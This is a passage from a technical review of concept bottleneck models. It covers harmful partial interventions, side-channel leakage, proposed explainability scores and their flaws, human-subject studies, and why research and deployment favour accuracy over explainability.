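*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) tested premise 3. Its co-authors include both Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, who also worked on Parisini and colleagues' critique of leakage.

They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

where R(S) is the average loss after correcting the concepts in S, and R(∅) is the average loss with no corrections. The side channel stays fixed. A positive value means that the corrections made the predictions worse. Full harm comes from correcting every concept and partial harm from correcting only some of them, which is what a busy user would normally do.

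Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can do unlimited harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. Their proof uses a model that predicts a number. A known concept C and an omitted fact U are each 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the true answer is C + bU for some b greater than 1. The model's concept score is wrong in a small share p of cases. Its side channel stores 0 if U matches the concept score and 1 if it doesn't. The label predictor has to combine the side channel with the concept score to recover U.

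In one example, b = 10, C is 1 and U is 0. The right answer is 1, but the model wrongly scores the concept as 0.

| | Concept score | Side channel | U as recovered | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 10 |

Correcting the concept changes how the label predictor interprets a 0 from the side channel. Across all cases, the average squared error rises from p to b²p. If p is 1% and b is 10, it rises from 0.01 to 1, although the side channel lacks only 0.08 bits of the one bit it should supply. Increasing b increases the harm without affecting either condition, so it has no upper limit.

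This result is about the size of errors, not how often they occur, because the prediction is wrong in a share p of cases both before and after the correction. More generally, when a model uses hard concepts, a correction changes its input only where a concept was wrong, so accuracy can't fall by more than the share of those cases. The proof also doesn't show that training with the intervention loss would produce such a code. That loss would favour a side channel that stored U directly, and correcting the concept would then remove the error.

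### Rewarding every step

The intervention loss checks the model only after every concept has been corrected. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises each correction that makes the prediction worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S).

Here S is a random set of concepts and i is one more concept. Training samples five such steps for each batch of examples. The monotonic loss adjusts the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, so the model can't reduce the penalty by distorting its concepts.

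The first tests of both losses used synthetic data with five known concepts and between two and fifteen omitted ones. Having only five known concepts made it possible to check all 120 orders of correction. Without either loss, 84% of the orders included a harmful step. The intervention loss removed full harm on average, but partial harm remained. Adding the monotonic loss cut the worst partial harm by up to 99.7%. Both full harm and the share of harmful orders tended to rise as the label depended more on the omitted concepts.

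Three hybrid models were trained on each of 80 lists of 50 concepts from CUB. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 in models trained with neither added loss, but lowered it by 0.0019 in models trained with the intervention loss. Each model was then tested with 512 random orders of correction.

| | Intervention loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful partial correction | 91.2% | 51.4% |
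| Worst partial harm, averaged over models | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Species accuracy | 78.2% | 78.1% |

Harmful partial corrections were common, but the average harm was tiny. Verghese and colleagues counted any increase in loss above 0.00000001 as harmful. The largest increase among thousands of partial corrections was 0.0054, which is like lowering the probability of the right species from 70% to 69.6%. These are averages over the test photographs, so a correction could still do much more harm to a particular prediction. Some of the harm may also come from CUB's noisy labels, which served as the "true" values.

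With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts also brought little benefit, reducing the average loss by only 0.0019, equivalent to raising a probability of 70% to about 70.1%. Either the model's predictions depended little on its concepts, or better predictions on some photographs cancelled out worse ones on others. If the predictions didn't depend on the concepts at all, corrections could never do harm and the monotonic loss would be 0, so low harm is a good sign only if corrections also help.

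Verghese and colleagues used a weight of 1 for the intervention loss on CUB, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga's selection procedure gave 5 for the hybrid. A higher weight might have made corrections more useful. But in the synthetic tests, which included much higher weights, the intervention loss still mainly reduced full harm, not partial harm.

One possible cause of harm is that a correction changes a concept while leaving related information in the side channel as it was. The label predictor then receives a combination that it never encountered in training. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by updating the side channel as well. Their model learns how its concepts and unnamed numbers vary together. With a single concept, the update to an unnamed number is

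change in unnamed number = (covariance / variance of concept) × change in concept.

If the covariance is 0.5, the variance is 1 and a correction raises the concept's logit by 4, the unnamed number's expected logit rises by 2. Marcou and colleagues also train with the intervention loss. On tasks with incomplete concept lists, their design was more accurate than competing ones, and corrections remained effective. But the answer still depends on unnamed numbers, so a better curve for this design doesn't mean its concepts explain more of the answer.

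### Is the claim unfalsifiable?

Premise 4 holds only if there is no definition of explainability, and Debot and Marra had published a suitable one eight months before Espinosa Zarlenga's paper. By their standard of representation interpretability, a model is less explainable the more its answers depend on unnamed information. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) measures this dependence.

The published accuracies give a rough upper bound on the hybrid's SIS. If the hybrid were no more accurate than the non-leaky model (47.6%) when relying on its concepts alone, removing its side channel would lower its accuracy by at least 25.7 percentage points. At least 25.7% of its predictions would therefore change, so its SIS would be at most 74.3%. The non-leaky model's SIS is 100%, so the hybrid is less explainable by this definition.

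The claim is falsifiable. If the hybrid kept its answers without the side channel, its SIS would be close to 100% and the claim would be false, at least for the side channel. The hybrid might also do better than 47.6% with its concepts alone, because joint training can leak information into the concept scores. The SIS doesn't count that leakage, so a full test would also need a leakage score.

This definition penalises any model for being more accurate than its concept list allows, which a defender of leakage could object to. If no model can exceed 47.6% using the concepts alone, a model with 60% accuracy can have an SIS of at most 87.6%, and each further point of accuracy lowers that limit by another point. Better training can't remove this trade-off between accuracy and one kind of explainability without better concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga may still be right that the extra accuracy justifies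 the loss of explainability, especially for users who mainly want to give the model hints. But for someone who needs to know why the model gave a particular answer, the information outside the named concepts could matter most.

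## Combining the measures and testing them on people

The hybrid model with 22 concepts has a good intervention curve, but many of its answers depend on unnamed information. A developer choosing between it and a simpler model has to decide which of these results matters more. Some researchers combine several measures into one score to rank models, while others report them side by side. Either way, someone has to check whether the numbers predict anything about people.

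No score has become standard, partly because most scores work only for some designs. Concept precision requires human labels for each photograph, the Energy Pointing Game requires people to mark the parts of each object, and leakage scores such as CTL require the true concepts. A model that takes its concepts from a language model or a sparse autoencoder usually has none of these. Counting concepts works for any model but doesn't show whether the concepts are named correctly.

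Where labels exist, they come mostly from one dataset, CUB. *Measuring What Matters* surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB, while the next most common dataset appeared in 22. Much of the evidence about these measures therefore depends on CUB's noisy labels.

### Clarity

Panousis and Marcos's score, Clarity, combines three quantities. Sparsity, S, is the average share of concepts that a model leaves switched off for a photograph. P is the precision of the concepts it switches on, and A is its species accuracy. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

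Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A).

The table compares two of their models on CUB. One gets its concept scores from a layer trained on human labels, the other from CLIP.

| | Human labels | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 0.696 | 0.832 |
| Sparsity | 0.962 | 0.837 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.153 |
| Ordinary average of the three | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Clarity | 0.69 | 0.34 |

The CLIP model switches on about 51 of the 312 concepts per photograph, and most of them are wrong. An ordinary average of accuracy, sparsity and precision hides much of this problem because the model's accuracy is high. Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three, which depends mostly on the smallest value. With a precision of 0.153, even perfect accuracy and sparsity would raise Clarity only to 0.35.

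Panousis and Marcos argue that a model needs all three qualities, so strength in one can't make up for failure in another. They also reject listing the three numbers separately, because a model with high accuracy and no correct concepts could still look competitive.

The harmonic mean only partly achieves this aim. A very low value for any one quality lowers the score sharply, but in the middle of the range a gain in one quality can still make up for a loss in another. With sparsity at 0.96, for example, Clarity stays the same if precision falls from 0.60 to 0.50 while accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. Setting a minimum for each quality, such as a precision of at least 0.5, would fit the argument better.

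Including accuracy also makes clarity a poor tool for studying the trade-off between explainability and accuracy, because accuracy is then on both sides of the comparison. Suppose a model has a sparsity of 0.96 and a precision of 0.50. If a better label predictor raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, clarity rises from 0.64 to 0.70, even though the model switches on exactly the same concepts for every photograph.

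Sparsity also depends on the length of the concept list. A model that switches on 60 of 3,000 concepts has a sparsity of 0.98, higher than the 0.96 of one that switches on 12 of 312, even though its explanations are five times as long. A developer could exploit this by adding concepts that the model never uses. However, doubling the list would raise the Clarity of the first model in the table only from 0.686 to 0.689.

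For every model, Panousis and Marcos choose the cut-off above which a concept counts as switched on by maximising Clarity. This makes the comparison fair, but a developer might prefer another cut-off. For a standard concept bottleneck model, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 raises accuracy from 61.7% to 79.3%, but reduces precision from 0.65 to 0.35 and Clarity from 0.71 to 0.55. A developer who needed the extra accuracy would therefore be using a model with a much lower Clarity score than the published one.

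### A comparison that mixes two formulas

Panousis and Marcos also use Clarity to compare their models with other designs. Some of the printed Clarity scores don't follow from the accuracy, sparsity and precision printed beside them. The table gives each score as printed, then recalculated with and without sparsity. "Top 32" means the model always keeps the 32 highest-scoring concepts.

| Model | Printed | With sparsity | Without sparsity |
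|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.634 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Panousis and Marcos's best model | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.635 |
| Top 32, human labels | 0.567 | 0.654 | 0.576 |
| Top 32, CLIP similarity | 0.231 | 0.324 | 0.245 |

The printed score for the standard model leaves out sparsity, while the score for the best model includes it. When both scores use the same formula, the gap between them shrinks from 0.083 to 0.006 or less. When Panousis and Marcos retrained their CLIP-based models with five different random seeds, the standard deviation of Clarity was about 0.01, so a gap of 0.006 could easily be due to chance.

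The latest version of the paper still contains these figures. It says that Clarity can leave out sparsity for models not designed to be sparse, which may explain the standard model's score. But the paper doesn't mention changing the formula for this comparison, and neither formula reproduces the scores of the two "top 32" models.

The two nearly tied models also have different strengths. The standard model has higher precision, 0.65 against 0.54, and the best model has higher accuracy, 77.5% against 61.7%. Giving precision twice the weight of the other two qualities would put the standard model ahead, by 0.70 to 0.66. The ranking of these two models therefore depends on how much a user cares about correct concepts.

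The scores for other designs also need caution, because Panousis and Marcos had to replace those designs' own concepts with CUB's attributes to measure precision. Oikarinen and colleagues' model got its Clarity of 0.35 with these attributes, which it was not built for. Panousis and Marcos acknowledge that this substitution may not reflect how such models normally work.

### Rewarding a short list

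Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a score that needs no concept labels. Their Concept-Efficient Accuracy (CEA) divides accuracy by a penalty for the number of concepts, m:

CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^β.

Here k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts needed to distinguish all the classes, which is 8 for CUB's 200 species. The exponent β sets the strength of the penalty, and Zhao and colleagues use 0.25. On CUB, the divisor is 1 for 8 concepts, 1.23 for 112 and 1.44 for 8,192. A model with 8,192 concepts and 70% accuracy therefore gets the same score as one with 8 concepts and 49% accuracy.

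The choice of β affects the ranking. Across eleven datasets, Rao and colleagues' design averages 77.3% accuracy with 8,192 concepts, and Oikarinen and colleagues' averages 72.9% with 718. Rao and colleagues' design leads by 4.4 points without a penalty but trails by 1.8 when β is 0.25. Zhao and colleagues' own design comes first on both accuracy and CEA, with 78.3% accuracy and an average of 545 concepts. On CUB, though, it would lose its lead over Res-CBM, an earlier design with fewer concepts, if β were above about 1.

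Zhao and colleagues describe CEA as bounded, but this holds only if a model needs at least k concepts. They calculate this minimum as if each concept were a yes-or-no signal, but their label predictor receives real numbers, which can carry more information. A model that reached 80% accuracy on CUB with two such concepts would have a CEA of 1.05. If a model encoded the species in a single score, the formula would divide by zero.

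CEA also doesn't depend on what the concepts mean, so replacing every concept name with a random word would leave the score unchanged. Zhao and colleagues check the names separately on three datasets, using CLIP to measure how well they match the images, and their design does best. But they had already used CLIP to discard concepts that matched the images poorly, so this check favours their method.

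### A profile instead of a score

Alshami and colleagues take the opposite approach in their test suite, CBM-Bench. For models with human-labelled concepts, it reports five properties: grounding, leakage, purity, output completeness and semantic coherence. They say that it does not provide a single ranking, and advise developers to look at the properties that matter for their application. A developer who expects users to correct concepts, for example, should look at grounding, leakage and purity.

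Purity measures whether each true concept has one predicted concept of its own. It uses the variation of information between a true concept c and a predicted concept ĉ, which is how uncertain each remains when the other is known:

VI = H(c | ĉ) + H(ĉ | c).

Agreement is 1/(1 + VI), so it equals 1 when each concept determines the other. For each true concept, Alshami and colleagues take the agreement of the best-matching predicted concept and subtract the agreement of the second best. Purity is the average of these differences.

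Suppose "black wings" and "large body" are unrelated, each occurs in half the photographs, and the model predicts both perfectly. For "black wings", the best agreement is 1. The "large body" score has a VI of 2 bits with "black wings" and so an agreement of 1/3, which makes purity, the gap between the two agreements, 0.67. If each concept occurred in only 1% of photographs, there would be so little uncertainty that the second-best agreement would be 0.86, and purity would be only 0.14 even though the predictions were still perfect. If two concepts always occurred together, their gap would be 0. Purity can therefore compare models on one dataset, but a lower value on another dataset may be due more to the data than to the model.

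Output completeness measures how quickly accuracy falls as researchers set concepts to 0, starting with those that most affect the correct class. If it falls quickly, the prediction depends on a few concepts. Alshami and colleagues measure this by the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, and conclude that hard models depend more heavily on a few concepts than soft models do.

That conclusion partly reflects the hard models' low accuracy. On PartImageNet, their accuracy starts at only 9% to 10%, so their area is bound to be small. The next table gives the published area and, in brackets, that area as a share of the model's starting accuracy.

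| Dataset | Hard models | Standard soft model | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.07–0.09 (10–12%) | 0.10 (14%) | 0.47 (64%) |
| PartImageNet | 0.01 (8–11%) | 0.06 (9%) | 0.50 (67%) |
| Pascal-Part | 0.11–0.19 (22–27%) | 0.11 (14%) | 0.42 (51%) |

Relative to its starting accuracy, the standard soft model loses accuracy about as quickly as the hard models on PartImageNet and more quickly on Pascal-Part. The result for concept embeddings holds on all three datasets, as expected, since the model's vectors carry so much extra information.

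A fast fall in accuracy isn't always a good sign either. If a single score secretly encoded the species, deleting it would immediately destroy the model's accuracy, and the model would look highly output-complete.

Purity and leakage gave consistent results. On all three datasets, hard models had higher purity than soft ones and almost no leakage. Some other measures conflicted. With Grad-CAM attribution, the concept embedding model was the best grounded on CUB, yet it did worst on the deletion test. Giving concepts more weight in training generally made models better at detecting a new attribute in Bader and colleagues' synthetic bird pictures, but worse at recognising that the old attribute had gone. Semantic coherence hardly separated the six models, which scored within six percentage points of one another on each dataset.

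Despite declining to rank models overall, Alshami and colleagues add three of the measures together as a rough guide to how safely people can correct a model's concepts:

intervention risk = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity).

EPG is the Energy Pointing Game score. The three terms have equal weights, but developers can set their own in advance. A lower risk is better, and soft models tended to have higher accuracy but also higher risk.

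This sum has the weaknesses of its parts, such as the EPG's dependence on the attribution method. Calculating it also doesn't involve anyone correcting the model. Alshami and colleagues plot the sum against accuracy, but whether a model with a lower risk responds better to correction has yet to be tested.

Profiles can also be slow to compute. Measuring semantic coherence on 2,405 images took 8 minutes for one design and almost 8 hours for another. Profiles let authors emphasise whichever property suits their model, but they at least show readers where two models differ, which a single score such as Clarity can hide.

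### Benchmarks with known answers

*Measuring What Matters* evaluates models by their intended use. One of its two benchmarks uses the Glorp and Drent robots to test decision support. Its main measure, Gain, is a model's accuracy after someone corrects its concepts, minus the accuracy of a black-box model.

The black box was 88% accurate. The table shows the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model that had all seven relevant concepts. The "expert" is a simulation that gets each concept right 80% of the time.

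| Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The model overtakes the black box after one correction, whether the correction uses the true value or the expert's. With the expert's corrections, its lead is slight, and it falls behind as further corrections introduce mistakes. Intervention curves are usually based on true labels, so they can greatly overstate what a fallible person would achieve.

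Overall, roughly 80% of the language model's answers were correct, about the same as the expert's. But its answers about whether a robot had knees were no better than guesses, and this concept needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, the benefits of the expert's and the language model's corrections swapped too. The overall accuracy of a person's corrections is therefore a poor predictor of how much those corrections help.

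Another experiment simulated a developer who adds a plausible but false piece of domain knowledge. The true rule gives knees a negative weight, but the developer forbids negative weights for that concept, so training sets the weight to zero. Before any corrections, the constrained model was more accurate than the original because it no longer relied on a concept it couldn't detect. After every concept was corrected, the original model was more accurate, having gained about 8 percentage points compared with 1 to 2 for the constrained model.

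The other benchmark tests automation. A model checks whether completed Sudoku boards are valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It passes uncertain boards to a person, and must be right about 99% of the boards it decides. The measure is

WorkSaved = share of boards decided − average share of concepts checked by a person.

With clear images, a standard concept bottleneck model decided 79.8% of boards without help, while the black box decided only 2.6%. When a person checked up to three concepts on each uncertain board, the share decided rose to 84.0% and WorkSaved rose to 81.9%. Checking all 27 concepts raised the share decided to 88.5%, but WorkSaved fell to 74.5% because the checking took so much effort. An intervention curve would show the improvement but not the effort spent on checking.

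The researchers designed these benchmarks to diagnose models, not to rank them. Gain and WorkSaved come closer than Clarity to measuring how much a model helps its user, but they rely on simulated users, who never misunderstand a concept name, lose interest or ignore the model's advice.

### Fifty people and eight models

Panousis and Marcos tested Clarity on people. They recruited 50 participants online, without requiring expertise in birds, and gave each one 30 photographs with a model's explanation. The explanation listed the concepts the model had switched on, in green if they supported its answer and in red if they opposed it. Participants used these concepts to judge whether the model had classified the bird correctly, rating their answer from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). Panousis and Marcos call the average rating "trust".

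The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with trust.

| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean of the three qualities | 0.97 |
| Precision | 0.94 |
| Ordinary average of the three qualities | 0.91 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 |

Each data point in these correlations is one model. The study used 100 photographs and 800 pairs of photographs and explanations, so there were eight models. The printed p-values for sparsity and accuracy match that number exactly. With eight data points, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation with trust runs from about 0.86 to above 0.99 for Clarity and from 0.70 to 0.99 for precision. These intervals overlap, so the study gives little reason to think that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does.

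The eight models also belong to two families. Those trained on human labels averaged 0.79 for trust and 0.56 for Clarity, while those based on CLIP averaged −0.03 and 0.25. If each family had four models, nearly 90% of the variation in Clarity was between the families. Almost any measure that separated the two families, including precision, would then correlate strongly with trust.

Panousis and Marcos tried to rule out the possibility that people simply liked shorter lists. In a regression with both Clarity and sparsity, only Clarity predicted trust. They report that leaving sparsity out of Clarity gives the same correlation, 0.9749. But the regression left out precision, which is the more important alternative explanation. The study is good evidence that people trust explanations containing correct concepts, but weaker evidence for combining precision with the other two qualities.

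### Trust is not understanding

Participants had to judge whether the model was right, so the study could have measured how often they judged correctly. Panousis and Marcos instead report how confident people were in each model.

Suppose two models each classify 60% of photographs correctly. People give the first a rating of 1 every time, and the second a rating of 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong. The first has a trust score of 1 and the second only 0.2, even though only the second model's explanations help people notice mistakes. Subtracting the average rating for wrong answers from the average for right ones would show this, because the result is 0 for the first model and 2 for the second.

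That figure would be useful because trust correlated negatively with accuracy. People tended to trust the less accurate models more, although with eight models this could be due to chance. The average rating for the CLIP family was close to "I can't tell", yet in the paper's main results on CUB these models identified the species correctly in 59% to 83% of photographs. Their explanations may have led people to doubt correct answers. But distrust could be reasonable if the listed concepts were mostly wrong, because a person can't verify an answer from false evidence.

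The length of the explanations may also have mattered. Panousis and Marcos showed participants up to 70 concepts per explanation, though they cite *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2023) for the finding that people prefer only a handful. Clarity would barely change with the number shown, since 5 concepts out of 312 give a sparsity of 0.98 and 70 give 0.78.

### When two measures disagree

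Alshami and colleagues used people to settle a direct conflict between two measures. Both test whether a concept discovered without human labels is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, such as wheels and eyes. Both start from the 15 images that activate the concept most strongly and the regions of those images that appear to matter.

The older measure, Concept Polysemantic Entropy, uses a vision-language model to describe each region in a few words. The score is the entropy of those descriptions, so it is high when they vary a lot. Alshami and colleagues introduced the Visual Polysemanticity Score, which uses an image network to turn each region into a vector and then groups similar vectors. A concept counts as polysemantic if its regions form clearly separate groups.

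The two measures gave nearly opposite results. Two designs, CFM and MSAE, were among the most polysemantic by the older measure but the least polysemantic by the new one. Alshami and colleagues considered the older measure flawed, partly because it contradicted the results in the designs' own papers. That argument is somewhat circular, and Jonas Fischer and Bernt Schiele co-wrote both CBM-Bench and the paper on CFM, so an independent check was valuable.

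Forty-five participants looked at highlighted regions for 60 concepts and judged how varied the regions were. They agreed fairly well, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The new measure had a correlation of 0.513 with their judgements, compared with 0.175 for the older one.

The p-values reported for these correlations are inconsistent. On the same data, the stronger correlation should have the smaller p-value, but the paper gives 0.023 for 0.513 and 0.002 for 0.175. The first would require about 20 data points and the second about 300. If both correlations came from all 60 concepts, the stronger would be highly significant and the weaker would not be significant. The study probably favours the new measure, but the paper notes that it hasn't shown a significant difference between the two.

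This kind of test is still more informative than a trust rating, because people judge the property that the measure is supposed to capture. But a correlation of 0.5 means the score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in their judgements.

### People making decisions with the models

The strongest evidence about explainability comes from studies in which people use a model's concepts to do a task. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and Marconato (2026) ran two such studies to test whether seeing the concepts, and being able to change them, improved the joint performance of the person and the model. Each study used a different task with two possible answers, and the 705 participants made 6,959 decisions in total.

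It did, but only when people found the task difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and participants interacted actively with the model. This makes sense because someone who finds a task easy needs little help, and someone who can't tell whether a concept is present can't correct it. Bogani and colleagues also discuss how inaccurate concept predictions may undermine trust in the model.

Clarity, CEA and intervention risk don't include any of the three conditions. Difficulty depends on the person as well as the task, and interaction depends partly on the interface. But before building a model, a developer could measure how easily people identify the concepts by asking several people to label the same images and checking how often they agree.

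*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied what people do when they can change a model's concepts. In a study with experts, only about half of the interventions corrected mistakes, and in the rest, participants adjusted concepts to see how the prediction would change. Members of the public who used an accurate model also intervened mainly to see how the prediction would change, and nearly 75% of their interventions changed whether a concept was present.

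Using intervention curves as a measure assumes that people intervene to correct errors. For someone exploring a model, deliberately setting a concept to a false value can be just as useful, because it shows how much the concept matters. The lay participants' recall of concepts eventually improved, which the researchers take as a sign that the participants were learning how the model worked. An intervention curve can't measure this benefit because it records only whether the model's answers improve.

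The experts intervened less as the study went on. The researchers suggest that the experts had formed a mental picture of the model's behaviour and no longer needed to test it. But the experts also said they gave little weight to the model's predictions and preferred their own intuition, so some may have lost interest. Asking the experts at the end of the study to predict the model's answers would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

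Lay participants intervened more often when the model was inaccurate, and they also reversed their own changes more often. Frequent interventions can therefore mean either that people are engaged or that the model is frustrating to use. The researchers add that people learning by trial and error must seek out explanations and test the model repeatedly, which may not be practical or obvious for every user.

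## Why research and deployment favour accuracy

Bogani and colleagues needed hundreds of participants to find out when concepts help people make decisions, whereas measuring a model's accuracy takes only a labelled test set and some computing time. This difference could create pressure to raise accuracy even if that makes models less explainable. There is evidence of such pressure in training, research, deployment and law, though the evidence is stronger in some than in others.

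### In training

Joint training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept losses, so both kinds of loss act on every concept score. Suppose a bird has black wings and the model gives that concept a probability p of 0.98. A small rise in the concept's logit reduces the concept loss at a rate of 1 − p. The concept loss therefore pushes the logit up with a strength of

λ(1 − p) = 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002,

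where 0.01 is the λ that Koh and colleagues used for the birds. If a lower logit would reduce the label loss at a faster rate than 0.0002, training lowers it. The push from the concept loss grows as p falls, but even at p = 0.5 it is only 0.005. Until the logit drops below 0, the concept still counts as present and concept accuracy stays the same. Training can therefore use the whole range above 0 to store information about the species.

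Choosing λ by task and concept accuracy, as Koh and colleagues did, can add to this pressure, because leakage lowers neither.

Independent training removes the pressure, because errors in predicting the label never change the concept predictor. Knab and colleagues think it is usually the better choice for reducing leakage and making corrections work, but it requires concept labels for training both parts of the model. It can also lower accuracy. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on fewer and fewer of CUB's concepts, the designs that limit leakage, such as independently trained ones, lost more accuracy than the others.

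Few researchers choose independent training. Knab and colleagues list the training schemes of 108 papers, counting nine papers under more than one scheme. Fifty used joint training, 50 used sequential training and 18 used independent training, but only nine used independent training alone.

Joint training has become less common. Of the 54 papers up to 2024, 32 used it, compared with 18 of the 54 since then. This probably has more to do with convenience than with concern about leakage. Many newer designs use CLIP without retraining it and train only the parts after it.

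### In research

Alshami and colleagues write that researchers still usually judge concept bottleneck models by concept and task accuracy alone. Researchers had described leakage and poor grounding by 2022, but later papers did not systematically test for them. Some papers also report how well corrections work, typically in the ideal case where someone sets every concept to its true value.

Knab and colleagues similarly find that many papers mainly try to improve predictive performance by changing a model's architecture, and that the field has no standard way to evaluate leakage or grounding. Their table of 108 papers lists the type of input, the source of the concepts and the label predictor, but not the measures each paper reported. The claim that accuracy dominates therefore rests on the judgement of people who have read much of this literature rather than on a count of the measures papers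 report.

Researchers who value explanations may still favour accuracy because it is easier to compare with earlier work. A researcher with a new design can look up the accuracy of earlier ones on CUB and try to beat it. If they use a leakage score published last year, there may be no results for earlier designs, and they would have to retrain the older models to get them.

The growing number of leakage scores, grounding tests and benchmarks since 2024 is evidence that researchers do work on explainability, even when its value is hard to quantify. But these measures mostly appear in papers about measurement, while papers that introduce new models still compete on accuracy.

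### A model from economics

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a worker whose job includes several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In a simplified version of their model, the worker puts effort a into accuracy and effort e into explainability, and chooses both to maximise

r₁a + r₂e − C(a + e).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for a unit of effort on accuracy and on explainability, and C is the burden of the total effort on the worker. An hour of work is equally hard on either task, so the worker puts all their effort into the one with the higher reward. If r₁ is 3 and r₂ is 1, the worker puts no effort into explainability, even if the employer values the two equally.

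The employer can't simply raise r₂ to match. When results are hard to measure, a reward based on them depends partly on luck, so workers who dislike risk want extra pay. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that it can be better to weaken the reward for the task that is easy to measure, or even to pay a fixed wage. The standard example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore neglects skills the tests leave out. They also suggested giving the two kinds of task to different people.

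This applies to concept bottleneck models only by analogy. No single employer sets the rewards in research, and many people in this field presumably chose it because they care about explanations. Effort on one goal can also help the other. For example, better concept labels make the explanations more truthful and can also raise accuracy.

The analogy suggests two remedies that don't require a perfect measure of explainability. Reviewers could stop treating a gain of one percentage point on CUB as a reason to publish, which would lower r₁. Teams could also evaluate models they didn't design, as Alshami and colleagues mostly did.

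### In deployment

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) wrote in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that concept bottleneck models often do not match the accuracy of an unrestricted network, "reducing the incentive to deploy them in practice." They gave this as a reason for their design, not as a finding about what companies do.

Their method adds concepts to a trained network. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and find the direction in the network's image vectors that best separates the two groups. A new image's score for the concept is how far its vector lies along that direction. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class from these scores.

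If this model is less accurate than the original network, they add a second predictor, the residual, which works directly on the image vector. They train it to make up for what the concepts miss, keeping the concept part fixed. The table gives accuracy for the first three datasets and AUC for the last two, which contain images of skin lesions.

| Dataset | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
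|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| CUB | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The residual closes between 76% and 94% of the accuracy gap to the original network, but it is also a side channel around the concepts. On CIFAR-100, removing it lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points, so at least 16% of the model's answers change.

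Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual changes an answer only when the concepts alone get it wrong, and that it leaves confident predictions as they are. This helps accuracy, but whenever the residual corrects a mistake, the concepts shown as the explanation support a different class from the one the model chose. The researchers also warn that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, which is when a developer has the most reason to add it.

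### What people say they want

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven survey studies of 2,475 people in the US and UK. In the first, participants rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable, even if it was accurate, in each of 20 uses. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. In a later study, participants rated the importance of explainability for models with accuracies from 60% to 90%. The average rating was slightly lower for the more accurate models, but stayed well above "moderately important" at every accuracy level.

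The results changed when participants had to choose between accuracy and explainability. In the largest study, 1,344 people moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they modestly favoured accuracy. Based on the reported statistics, the average was about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference.

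When people considered explainability on its own, they rated it as more important if the stakes were high. But high stakes also made them very slightly more willing to give it up for accuracy.

We can learn little from these answers about the choice a developer usually faces. One end of the slider was an AI that is "not at all accurate", which would be useless however good its explanations were. De Santis and colleagues' concept bottleneck model was only three percentage points less accurate than a black box on CUB, and the survey didn't cover differences that small. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

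Longer discussion produced less uniform preferences. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability in four scenarios. They favoured accuracy in the two healthcare scenarios, but in the other two they valued explainability as much as accuracy or more, partly because explanations help individuals and society to learn and improve.

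Philosophers have made a similar distinction. Fazelpour describes Alex John London's view that accuracy and reliability matter more than explanation in areas such as healthcare. Boris Babic and colleagues agree about diagnosis but would accept some loss of accuracy when an AI allocates resources, because people who are refused a resource are owed a fair procedure. Participants in Nussberger and colleagues' study instead favoured accuracy more strongly when the resource was scarce, although this effect disappeared in a version of the study that didn't mention that scarcity could vary.

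All of this concerns attitudes, and people's behaviour may differ. Nussberger and colleagues cite one experiment in which people knew that an AI chose jokes better than humans did, but avoided it because it seemed opaque.

### In law

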